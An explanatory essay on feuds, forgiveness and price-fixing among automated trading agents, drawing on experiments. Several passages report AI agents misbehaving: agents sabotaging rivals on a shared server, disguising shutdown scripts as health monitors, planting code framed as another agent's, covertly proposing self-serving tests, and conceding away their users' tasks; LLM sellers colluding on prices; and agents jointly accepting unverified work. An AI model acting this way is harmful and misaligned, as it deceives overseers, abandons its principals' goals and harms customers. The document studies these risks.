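If a fault delays a payment that a buyer's agent sent on time, the seller may wrongly suspend the buyer's service for missing the payment. The buyer's agent may then conclude that the seller cheated and post a bad rating. The seller may post one in return, and two honest traders are then punishing each other.

Counter-punishment is punishing someone for having punished, and when it repeats it becomes a feud. Feuds can easily destroy more than the cheating that started them, because a single punishment at the usual 1-to-3 ratio wastes four times as much as one act of cheating in the book swap.

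### Errors between tit-for-tat traders

A single accident can start a feud between two agents that both follow tit-for-tat. Suppose A and B swap books repeatedly, and each does the opposite of what it intended in 1% of rounds, for example because an upload failed. If A fails to deliver, B withholds its book in the next round, A withholds in the round after that, and they keep alternating until another error occurs. That error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both agents withholding in every round until a further error occurs.

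In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes: both deliver, only A delivers, only B delivers, or neither does. Each agent's average payoff is (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5, compared with 2 for honest trade. Rarer errors delay this decline but don't reduce it, because the errors also take longer to cancel out. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that an agent delivers falls to 75% after about 34 rounds and to 57% after 100, which takes under two hours for agents that trade once a minute.

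*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily rare errors drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance, and that some unconditional generosity repairs it. A generous agent randomly forgives a fixed share of its partner's cheating. The table shows the effect in the book swap when both agents are equally generous and the error rate is 1%.

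| Share of cheating forgiven | Deliveries in the long run | Smallest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.51 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 0.57 |
| 1 in 4 | 96% | 0.68 |
| 1 in 3 | 97% | 0.77 |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | none below 1 |

The last column shows how forgiveness weakens deterrence. An agent that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if its partner retaliates, so the threat weakens as retaliation becomes less likely. Forgiving half of all cheating restores almost full cooperation between honest agents, but it also makes deliberate cheating worthwhile. A little forgiveness provides most of the benefit. An agent that forgives one offence in ten gets 92% of deliveries and loses very little deterrence.

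Forgiveness should also be hard to predict. An agent that retaliates only after two offences in a row never retaliates against a partner that cheats every second round. That partner averages 2.5 per round, while the forgiving agent averages 1, the same as if both always cheated.

People adjust to errors without anyone telling them to. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with a one-in-eight chance that the computer would reverse a move. Players knew about their own reversals but not their partner's. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds just after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and the lenient strategies were among the most successful. In the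 earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 also forgave a single offence, but only after the researchers mentioned that players make mistakes.

### Feuds between people

A feud can start without an error if the people being punished resent it. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) added a final stage to each round of Fehr and Gächter's project game, in which subjects learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people back. When the groups changed every round, subjects retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. Just over half of the retaliations matched the original punishment and 13% exceeded it. In the last round, subjects contributed an average of 3.1 tokens out of 20, compared with 9.3 in a control session where nobody could retaliate.

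Nikiforakis (2008) concludes in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* that cooperation broke down because cooperators became less willing to punish free riders. The groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let punishment continue for as long as the subjects kept it going. Most subjects saw the danger of feuds and avoided them. When feuds could carry over from one round to the next, subjects punished much less, and their cooperation and earnings fell progressively behind those of groups in which nobody could take revenge. The threat of feuds may therefore harm a market even when no feuds are visible, because its members let cheating pass for fear of starting one. Reprisals against agents that reported crimes in CoordX World could have the same effect.

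Feuds were much more common in the experiment reported in *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012). Ninety-six students played in groups of four. In each of three periods, they chose whether to put €1 into a group project and then had five rounds in which to punish each other. A student could spend up to €1 per target, and the target lost three times the amount spent. Everyone could see who had punished whom. The researchers counted a feud whenever A punished B, B punished A, and A punished B again. They found 71 feuds, about one per group in each period. The average feud lasted 3.9 of the five rounds, and nearly half stopped only because the rounds ran out.

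A feud followed 23% of the time when a contributor punished a free rider, and about half the time when a free rider punished a contributor or the two had behaved alike. The students seem to have accepted punishment more readily when they could see what it was for. In every round after the first, being provoked predicted punishment, while the original contributions mattered less and less.

Students who took part in feuds left with €10.44 on average, while those who stayed out left with €17.05. The share of students who contributed still rose from 48% to 72% over the three periods, so feuds don't always destroy cooperation. Fehl and colleagues attribute the rise to the first round of punishment, which mostly hit free riders. A few students also learned to delay revenge until the round they expected to be last, when nobody could retaliate.

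When the same researchers had students play in pairs, there was only about one feud for every nine pairs. Two partners can stop cooperating with each other, which costs less than paying for punishment.

### Blame, proportion and speed

Software agents create additional ways for retaliation to escalate, such as blaming the wrong agent, which is easy when wallets are anonymous and programs can imitate each other. An innocent agent that is sanctioned has good reason to see the sanction as an attack, and Fehl and colleagues' figures suggest that unjustified punishment is about twice as likely as justified punishment to start a feud.

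Retaliation can also escalate because each side believes it is only getting even. *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* describes an earlier experiment by Shergill and colleagues in which pairs of people tried to return the same force they had just received, and the force escalated. In the paper's own experiment, the force rose to a similar level and then stopped rising, and people who faced their partner pressed less hard than people behind a curtain. The cause in people is partly physical, so the result doesn't carry over directly to software. But two agents could easily misjudge each other's losses in the same way. An agent that blocks a rival for ten minutes may estimate the damage at $1, while the rival knows it lost $3 in sales.

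Small misjudgements compound. If a feud starts with a $1 sanction and each reply is 20% larger than the last, the tenth reply costs $6 and the twentieth $38. At one reply per second, the sixtieth would come after a minute and cost more than $56,000, before either owner had time to react. A spending limit would normally stop the agents well before that. If each reply were 20% smaller than the last, the sanctions would total less than $5 however long the feud lasted.

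Agents that run on the same model can also retaliate all at once. Suppose a hundred buyers' agents use one seller, whose server fails for a minute, and each agent has a 2% chance of mistaking this for cheating. If they judge independently, about two of them retaliate. If they always reach the same judgment, there is a 98% chance that none retaliates and a 2% chance that all of them do. The average is two in both cases, but retaliation by all hundred could put the seller out of business even if it could withstand retaliation by two.

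Anthropic found this kind of uniformity in several experiments published in August 2026. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, all the agents defected at once. When agents had to share a system for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that agents with different owners and histories should vary more, but still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

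### Wikipedia's bots

The best-known record of software apparently fighting software comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that do routine editing such as fixing links and removing vandalism. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) examined every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. Over the ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 times for people reverting people.

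Bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts, so the totals don't show that bots are more prone to conflict. Tsvetkova and colleagues put more weight on the finding that bots returned each other's reverts more often than people did, typically about a month apart, with some exchanges continuing for years. Most of the exchanges involved bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers blamed a lack of formal coordination between the bots' owners.

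Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, argue that Wikipedia's bots were almost never fighting when they reverted each other. In one typical case, people kept changing the punctuation in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. After each change, whichever bot found it first updated the pages that pointed to the old title, so bots doing the same job undid each other's edits. If every revert counted as conflict, the largest bot conflict on record would be from March 2013, when Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots. Those edits had added links that Wikipedia later moved to a central database, and Addbot's owner had asked for and received permission to delete the old copies.

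Geiger and Halfaker examined 561,936 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia and found that 94% drew no response from the other bot on the same article. On the English Wikipedia, they could identify only 1.4% as part of a real conflict, although they may have missed some. Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and Geiger previously had, but they published their data and code, and their reading of individual cases is convincing. The original study's count of reverts is sound, but the study was mostly wrong to describe them as fights.

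In one real fight, from April 2010 to October 2012, a bot called Mathbot kept adding links in a long format to lists of mathematicians, and FrescoBot kept shortening them. They reverted each other 41 times before anybody noticed. In July 2016, one bot was repairing broken references while a bug in another broke them again. They reverted each other 41 times on a single article in four days, and 396 times across 15 pages. In both cases, the owners did not disagree, and the fight ended soon after somebody told the owner of the faulty bot. Neither pair of bots escalated, because they could do nothing worse than undo an edit.

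### Three agents on one server

In another of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, the language-model agents did have worse options. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and asked each to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. The program could end up in only one language, so the three tasks were incompatible. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Each model went through 120 four-hour episodes. Anthropic based the design on something it had seen in real use.

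Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that searched for rival processes and shut them down in a loop. They also disguised some of their sabotage. An Opus 4.6 agent working in Rust planned to have its program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone. Opus 4.8 made one of its shutdown scripts look like a system health monitor. Agents also planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent, which could bring a third party into a feud over something it hadn't done.

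The episodes ended in one of four ways:

- Under force, one agent locked the others out, for example by revoking their administrator rights.
- Under passivity, all but one of the agents gave up and refused to escalate.
- Under a truce, all three agreed on a way to stop.
- Some were never settled within the four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Anthropic attributes this to the older models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In the successful episodes, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent. They then left apologies in files and commit messages (notes that accompany code changes), removed their malicious programs and asked a human to step in. "My peers have behaved with integrity," an Opus 4.8 agent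 wrote. "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

The 98% figure covers only how Mythos 5's episodes ended, and some involved aggression before that. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others, then later reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic notes that its more capable models can take forceful action faster, so the models that were more willing to make peace could also do more damage first. In a market, a rival company might act before the agent makes peace.

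In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each language. The Rust agent proposed measures that looked neutral but on which it expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal self-serving "but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

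The experiment took place on a shared server, not in a market, and the researchers had assigned the conflict. Trading agents usually have something to gain from each other and can walk away from a bad partner, while each of these three could succeed only if the others failed. They also had administrator access to the same machine, and an agent would rarely have that kind of access to a competitor's systems. On the other hand, three copies of one model may find it easier to make peace than agents from rival developers would. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can mistake conflicting instructions for hostility, but we can't infer much from it about how often trading agents would attack one another.

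### Limits on retaliation

An owner can prevent runaway feuds by limiting how long or how hard an agent retaliates. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares limited retaliation with grim trigger in games where players can repeatedly revise their moves before a deadline and occasionally make mistakes. As the games got longer, payoffs stayed fairly stable under limited retaliation but fell drastically under grim trigger, because a single error ends cooperation for good under grim trigger. In the book swap, two grim-trigger agents that each err in 1% of rounds can expect their first error after about 50 rounds.

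A limit on the size of each sanction is easy to program but can weaken deterrence, since p × L must still exceed G. If victims punish half of all cheating in the book swap, any cap below 2 makes cheating profitable. Small sanctions may also encourage feuds. Fehl and colleagues, who capped each punishment at €1, saw about thirty times as many feuds per group as Nikiforakis and Engelmann, whose subjects could spend all their remaining money on one punishment. The experiments differed in other ways too, but people may be more reluctant to provoke someone who can punish them severely.

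It would be better to leave the first sanction at full strength and restrict the replies to it. In Nikiforakis's first experiment, fewer people punished cheats when the punished side had the last word. A rule against replying to a justified sanction would solve this if both agents agreed on which sanction came first and whether it was justified. But in the delayed-payment example, the seller thinks the feud began with a missed payment, and the buyer thinks it began with the suspension. Attaching evidence to each sanction, such as the missing transaction, would at least give the other agent a chance to spot the mistake before it replies.

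### Apologies and repairs

A victim that forgives an error absorbs the loss, but the agent that made the error can also repair it. In a contrite version of tit-for-tat, that agent accepts retaliation for its own accidents. If A fails to deliver by mistake, B withholds its book in the next round while A delivers, and both then return to honest trade. Each gets 3 over the two rounds instead of 4.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that generosity is highly effective against partners that have not adapted to errors, but that contrition restores cooperation even faster among partners that have adapted. Contrition works only when an agent knows it made a mistake. If A delivered properly and B's software lost the file, A made no mistake and will treat B's retaliation as unprovoked, so the pair still needs some generosity. A third strategy, Pavlov, changes its move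 whenever the last round went badly. Two Pavlov agents recover from an error after one round of mutual cheating, but in the book swap one round is too short a punishment to deter deliberate cheating. Claude's Forgiver strategy had the same weakness.

Talking also helps language models return to cooperation. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studied agents in a repeated dilemma in which some moves went wrong by accident. Without messages, agents with a neutral personality retaliated harshly. When they could exchange messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after both sides had defected rose from 9% to 22%, though they still failed to return about four times out of five. The messages let partners tell an accident from a change of plan. The gains came from pairs that communicated honestly, and agents with another personality almost always defected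 whether or not they could talk.

An apology alone is not very convincing, because a cheat can apologise after every theft. Handing over the missing file, refunding the payment or delivering first in the next deal is more convincing because it removes the profit from cheating. The agents in Anthropic's truces did something similar when they deleted their own malicious code. A false accusation is harder to repair, since other traders may already have acted on it.

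### Agreed tests and human referral

When two agents disagree about the facts, they can agree on a test and accept the result. A buyer and seller that dispute a dataset's quality could both check the same hundred randomly chosen records. The Mythos 5 tournaments show that agents can invent such procedures and follow them without an arbiter, but also that the choice of test can decide the outcome. As a safeguard, one agent can list several acceptable tests and the other can pick one, which makes it risky to list a biased test. Owners should also limit beforehand what their agents may concede, because the losing agents in the tournaments gave up their users' goals without asking.

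Referring disputes to humans worked well on Wikipedia once somebody noticed the problem. Every approved bot there has an owner who must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. Even a real disagreement over whether Mathbot should link to certain pages that other bots removed ended in a compromise after two months and 17,500 words of discussion. Markets with anonymous owners lack these arrangements. Two owners can still agree to call each other, but an owner who is asleep can't intervene when agents exchange sanctions every second.

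An agent should therefore stop retaliating while it waits for a person. Pausing only the dispute loses little business, whereas an agent that makes one deal a minute would lose 480 deals if it stopped all business for eight hours overnight. A rival could exploit a full stop by starting a dispute every evening. Even a limited pause works badly if only one side does it, because the other can keep inflicting losses. A sensible rule might be to keep up defensive measures, such as blocking the other agent, and let the owner decide on anything that would do new harm.

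### Making threats less destructive

All of these methods try to prevent or shorten a conflict. Other methods reduce the damage when a threat is carried out. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as it would otherwise be, however the bargaining turns out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) discusses one kind, in which an owner gives an agent an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, as a harmless target for threats.

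Suppose an extorter can destroy 3 units of any trader's wealth and demands 0.9 units to refrain. Suppose also that owners instruct their agents to treat the deletion of a worthless file exactly as they would treat a loss of 3 units. The extorter can now threaten the file instead and expect the same response. If 90 of 100 targets pay, it still collects 81 units. When it carries out its threat against the other ten, their owners lose nothing, instead of a combined 30 units.

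An extorter that is indifferent between the two threats might still choose the harmful one. The paper suggests making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, so that the extorter prefers to threaten the file. But if the extorter ignores the file, this adjustment still changes how the agent responds to the real threat, perhaps for the worse. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't hurt the extorter, so the extorter has no reason to resist it, but it also doesn't discourage extortion.

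The extorter must also believe that the agent will pay to protect a worthless file. An announcement is weak evidence of this, because an owner would benefit from announcing a surrogate goal and then ignoring threats against it. Surrogate goals can also weaken sanctions for cheating. An agent might stay honest to keep other traders from deleting the file, but its owner would lose nothing if they did, and could profit by switching to an agent that cheats.

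## Punishment that protects a cartel

Retaliation can deter any act, including one that benefits other people. Suppose two agents sell the same weather data, which costs almost nothing to copy, for $10 a file. If one lowers its price, the other can retaliate by selling at cost from then on. Both earn more by staying at $10, for the same reason that repeat partners earn more by keeping their agreements. But this threat harms customers because it deters price cuts.

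Competitors that hold prices up in this way are colluding, and together they form a cartel. A cartel has no arbiter even where courts work well, because no court will enforce a promise to overcharge customers. Its members therefore have to punish one another themselves.

### How many sellers a threat can hold together

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods and customers always buy the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, the price that a single seller without competitors would choose, they earn a combined profit of M per round, or M/n each. A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent wins every customer and earns almost M. If the others respond with grim trigger, the price falls to cost and nobody earns anything in later rounds. Staying at the high price pays at least as well when

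(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | Smallest δ that protects the high price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Two sellers need a δ of at least 1/2, the same as two partners in the book swap, and eight need at least 7/8. M cancels out, so a cartel is no easier or harder to sustain in a more lucrative market.

δ is the weight that sellers put on next round's profit, and a round lasts as long as rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. Suppose profit a year from now counts for 90% as much as profit today. If sellers respond once a year, δ is 0.9 and a cartel can have up to ten members. If they respond once a month, δ is about 0.991 and it can have up to 114. For software that checks rivals' prices every minute, the number of sellers hardly matters in this calculation. Sellers must still agree on a price without discussing it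 and make the threat of punishment believable.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Most research on whether software can do this unaided goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its pricing programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both sellers charged last time. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the table with the result. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

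Pairs of these programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, its rival responded by cutting its own. Both gradually returned to the old price over the next several rounds, so the punishment was temporary, unlike in grim trigger.

Q-learning is slow. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, allowed similar programs up to a billion rounds of training, whereas two language-model agents settled into high prices after 195 rounds on average. Q-learners also tend to stop colluding when they meet an unfamiliar rival, because each has adapted to the partner it trained with. In 2023 Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed that learning programs can reach high prices without any punishment, simply because they experimented too little to discover that undercutting is profitable.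 Those prices look the same as prices sustained by punishment.

### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

An observer can learn little about punishment from a stable cartel, because nobody cuts prices and so nobody gets punished. In their October 2026 audit, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu therefore forced a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues had, and extended the test to language models.

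Researchers paused a simulated market with two sellers and copied it, including the agents' memories and the random numbers behind their later choices. In the copy, they made one agent lower its price for one round, then let both markets continue. Any difference between the two markets in the rival's next price had to be a response to the cut, apart from some noise in models run by outside companies. If both agents had been charging 1.81 and the forced agent dropped to 1.63, a rival that also dropped to 1.63 in the next round would have a response of 1, a full match.

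In this market, a seller that cares only about its current profit responds to a rival's price cut with a cut 0.29 to 0.44 times as large, because it has to compete with the lower price. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the forced cut was unprofitable. The test detected punishment by agents instructed to punish. It also confirmed the earlier result for Q-learners, which responded with 1.3 times the original cut and made it unprofitable.

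The researchers then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned it more. They varied the kind of rival each model faced in training, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run for each kind of rival. Prices and profits are on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

| Rival in training | Price | Profit | Response to a price cut |
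|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A tit-for-tat program | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A program that cheats | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The agent that trained against its own copies learned a fixed markup of half a unit over its cost and ignored its rival. The second agent, which trained against tit-for-tat, learned not to undercut, but since tit-for-tat never cuts first, the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut. Two copies of this agent therefore charged monopoly prices, but neither would have retaliated against a price cut, so a 10% cut would have been profitable. The same happened in all three training runs of this kind.

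The cheating program undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% about half the time, and the third agent learned to match its cuts. Two copies of this agent matched each other's cuts in full, which made a 10% cut unprofitable. An owner might reasonably train an agent this way to protect it against competitors that cheat. If a competitor buys the same agent, the two can enforce a cartel that neither owner asked for.

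This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and only narrowly in two of those. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even in pairs that enforced high prices, cuts of up to 5% tended to raise the profit of the copy that made them, while cuts of 20% did not.

Against the cheating program, too, the language models could have done better than matching. A costly price war would have stopped the program from cheating for ten rounds and earned more overall, but the models tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely to learn from it. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed 30 times as much experience. When the researchers forced price wars into the language models' training, the models learned to wage them, but mostly in situations like the forced ones.

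Language models given only a prompt and no extra training rarely punished price cuts. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested as sellers, only GPT-5.2 did, matching a 10% cut in full. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, compared with at most 16% for any other model.

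The trained models were tiny by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how often today's best models would enforce a cartel. Its more lasting result is that two pairs of agents can charge the same prices and earn the same profits even if only one pair would punish a price cut.

### Evidence from prices alone

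Most other studies of pricing agents report prices without forcing an agent to deviate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the prompt. The version that mostly repeated the instruction about profit led to near-monopoly profits. The other version, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices.

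The researchers also looked for signs of punishment and found that, under the first prompt, an agent cut its price by about 10 cents for every dollar its rival had cut in the previous round. This is weak evidence of a threat, because Tran and Yu found the same kind of pattern in an agent that considered only its current profit and so had no reason to punish.

A second test by Fish and colleagues is more convincing. They returned the market to an earlier state and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This increased the agent's price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the agents kept prices up partly to avoid a price war, whether or not the rival would have started one. Tran and Yu's second agent similarly avoided cutting its price, even though its copy would not have responded.

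The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. The audit followed the same procedure, but only two of its eight sessions were cartel-like, which is hard to reconcile with that report. The audit's sessions were shorter, and prices in two of them were still falling at round 100, so neither result establishes how this model usually behaves.

Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight Claude agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

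The private messages are clear evidence of collusion, and they show how easily agents can agree on a price. Matching prices are much weaker evidence, because competing sellers of the same product also charge the same price. Anthropic also calls the matching prices collusion, but does not say how high they were or what happened to an agent that undercut the others.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets in which sellers use models from different companies. In each run, four agents set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The study used the cheapest model from each of four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

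| Sellers | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers charged the highest prices but earned the lowest profits, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. A regulator that looked only at profits might mistake this market for a competitive one. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs also got stuck at a price of 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium even though each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

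Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50, so copies of one model can arrive at a common price without communicating. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed stable after that in markets without GPT.

After those first 30 rounds, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the round following a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. High prices in these markets seem to have depended more on inertia than on punishment. An undercut could be as small as a cent, though, so Lee's figures do not show how the agents would have responded to a large one.

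A threat could have worked in this market. Its products were not quite identical, so a seller that cut its price would not have won every customer. I calculate from the market's demand formula that the threat of permanent competition would protect the monopoly price when δ is above about 0.56. For four sellers of identical goods, the threshold is 0.75.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the programs' responses to each other mattered, because software that was just better at judging what drivers would pay should have raised margins even with one adopter. But the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns when each station adopted the software,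 and they could not force a station to cut its price and see how its competitor responded.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that prices can be high without threats even when every seller is maximising its profit. Economists usually regard threats as part of the definition of collusion, and take high prices without them to mean that some seller is failing to maximise its profit.

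Suppose, for example, that A and B sell the same file, which costs nothing to supply, and customers will pay up to $10. B ignores A's price and picks its own at random, charging $10 in 60% of rounds and $5 in the rest. A can charge $4.99 and sell in every round, or charge $9.99, sell only when B charges $10, and average about $6 a round. If A is a program that learns from its results, it will settle on $9.99. B then sells in the other 40% of rounds and averages $2 a round, and customers pay about $8 on average for a file that costs nothing to supply.

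B never reacts to A, so its pricing contains no threat. A's program only searches for its most profitable price. B could earn more for a while by charging $9.98 every time, but A's program would soon learn to undercut any steady price.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this happens with a wide class of learning programs, those whose average profit ends up at least as high as any single fixed price would have earned. If one seller uses such a program and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both get a substantial share of the monopoly revenue. Their numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level.

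A short reply, *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026), objects to the word "collusion" because collusion takes at least two parties, and in this outcome only one seller is behaving uncompetitively. This seems right as a matter of definition. Customers overpay whether or not the outcome is called collusion, but a regulator looking for a conspiracy or a threat would find neither.

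### Collusion that outlives its reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that language models can keep colluding after the threat or reward behind the collusion is removed. Removing the threat or reward that holds a cartel together might therefore fail to restore competition, although the experiment was about checking work and did not involve prices.

Two agents repeatedly checked each other's reviews of computer code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log never fit in the short messages the agents could exchange, so they were supposed to reject everything. But they earned points for judging correctly whether the partner had done the task properly, which usually favored accepting. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both accepted. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and resumed it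 several times with one thing changed. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted, for 15 histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
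| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Despite the zeros for replacing one agent, the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 56–99% of its decisions; only the newcomer always followed the rule. While the reward continued, collusion often returned, even when the newcomer ran on a different company's model. Erasing only part of the agents' memories usually failed too.

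The most reliable fix was to make the rule possible to follow. When the agents learned they could now send complete logs, they read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This suggests they had mostly been working around an impossible rule, which is more innocent than fixing prices. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets but could not use them, because new agents did not price competitively to begin with. It is still unknown whether price-fixing agents are as hard to reform.

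### What competition law covers

Competition law has traditionally targeted secret deals. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the American approach as a ban on backroom agreements, on the assumption that fair prices will follow. Charging the same high price as a competitor is not an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint of parallel conduct needs further facts that suggest an agreement. European Union law also covers looser "concerted practices", but in the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993 the EU's highest court held that parallel prices prove such a practice only if they have no other plausible explanation.

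Under these rules, the price floors that Anthropic's agents negotiated over their private channel would be much easier to prosecute than the matching prices on the public board. On the private channel, competitors exchanged messages and agreed on prices, and an owner would struggle to argue that this didn't count because software wrote the messages. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, has said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Owners also can't rely on asking the model. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude, it said it would not.

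Legislators could go further and ban pricing software that punishes price cuts. But price wars also happen under ordinary competition, and customers benefit while they last. A rule that stopped sellers from matching a rival's cut would outlaw ordinary competition. A ban would need to target responses large enough to make the original cut unprofitable, which regulators can test for by forcing a price cut and observing the response. They could require firms to hand over a working copy of their pricing agent for this test, but they would also have to simulate the market realistically.

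Deciding whom to hold responsible is also difficult. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents kept the price high but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that slightly undercut them. A regulator would therefore identify a different seller depending on whether it looked for the one leading prices up or the one gaining the most.

### Remedies

The right remedy depends on why prices are high. If an agent keeps its price high out of habit or because it misreads the market, its owner may be able to lower the price by changing the prompt, as the two versions of Fish and colleagues' instructions suggest. Fining the owner for a conspiracy that never took place would make little sense.

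Authorities can try to weaken a real cartel by making undercutting harder for its members to detect. If members notice only half of all price cuts, and a member that gets away with one keeps undercutting, the smallest δ at which eight sellers can keep colluding rises from 0.875 to 0.93. Sealed bids work partly this way, because a member can undercut the others without their knowing at once. Idowu and colleagues also describe a case in which container shipping companies had been announcing price rises they were not bound to carry out. The European Commission made them stop but did not fine them. Customers could still see actual prices, but the companies lost a way to signal their plans to each other.

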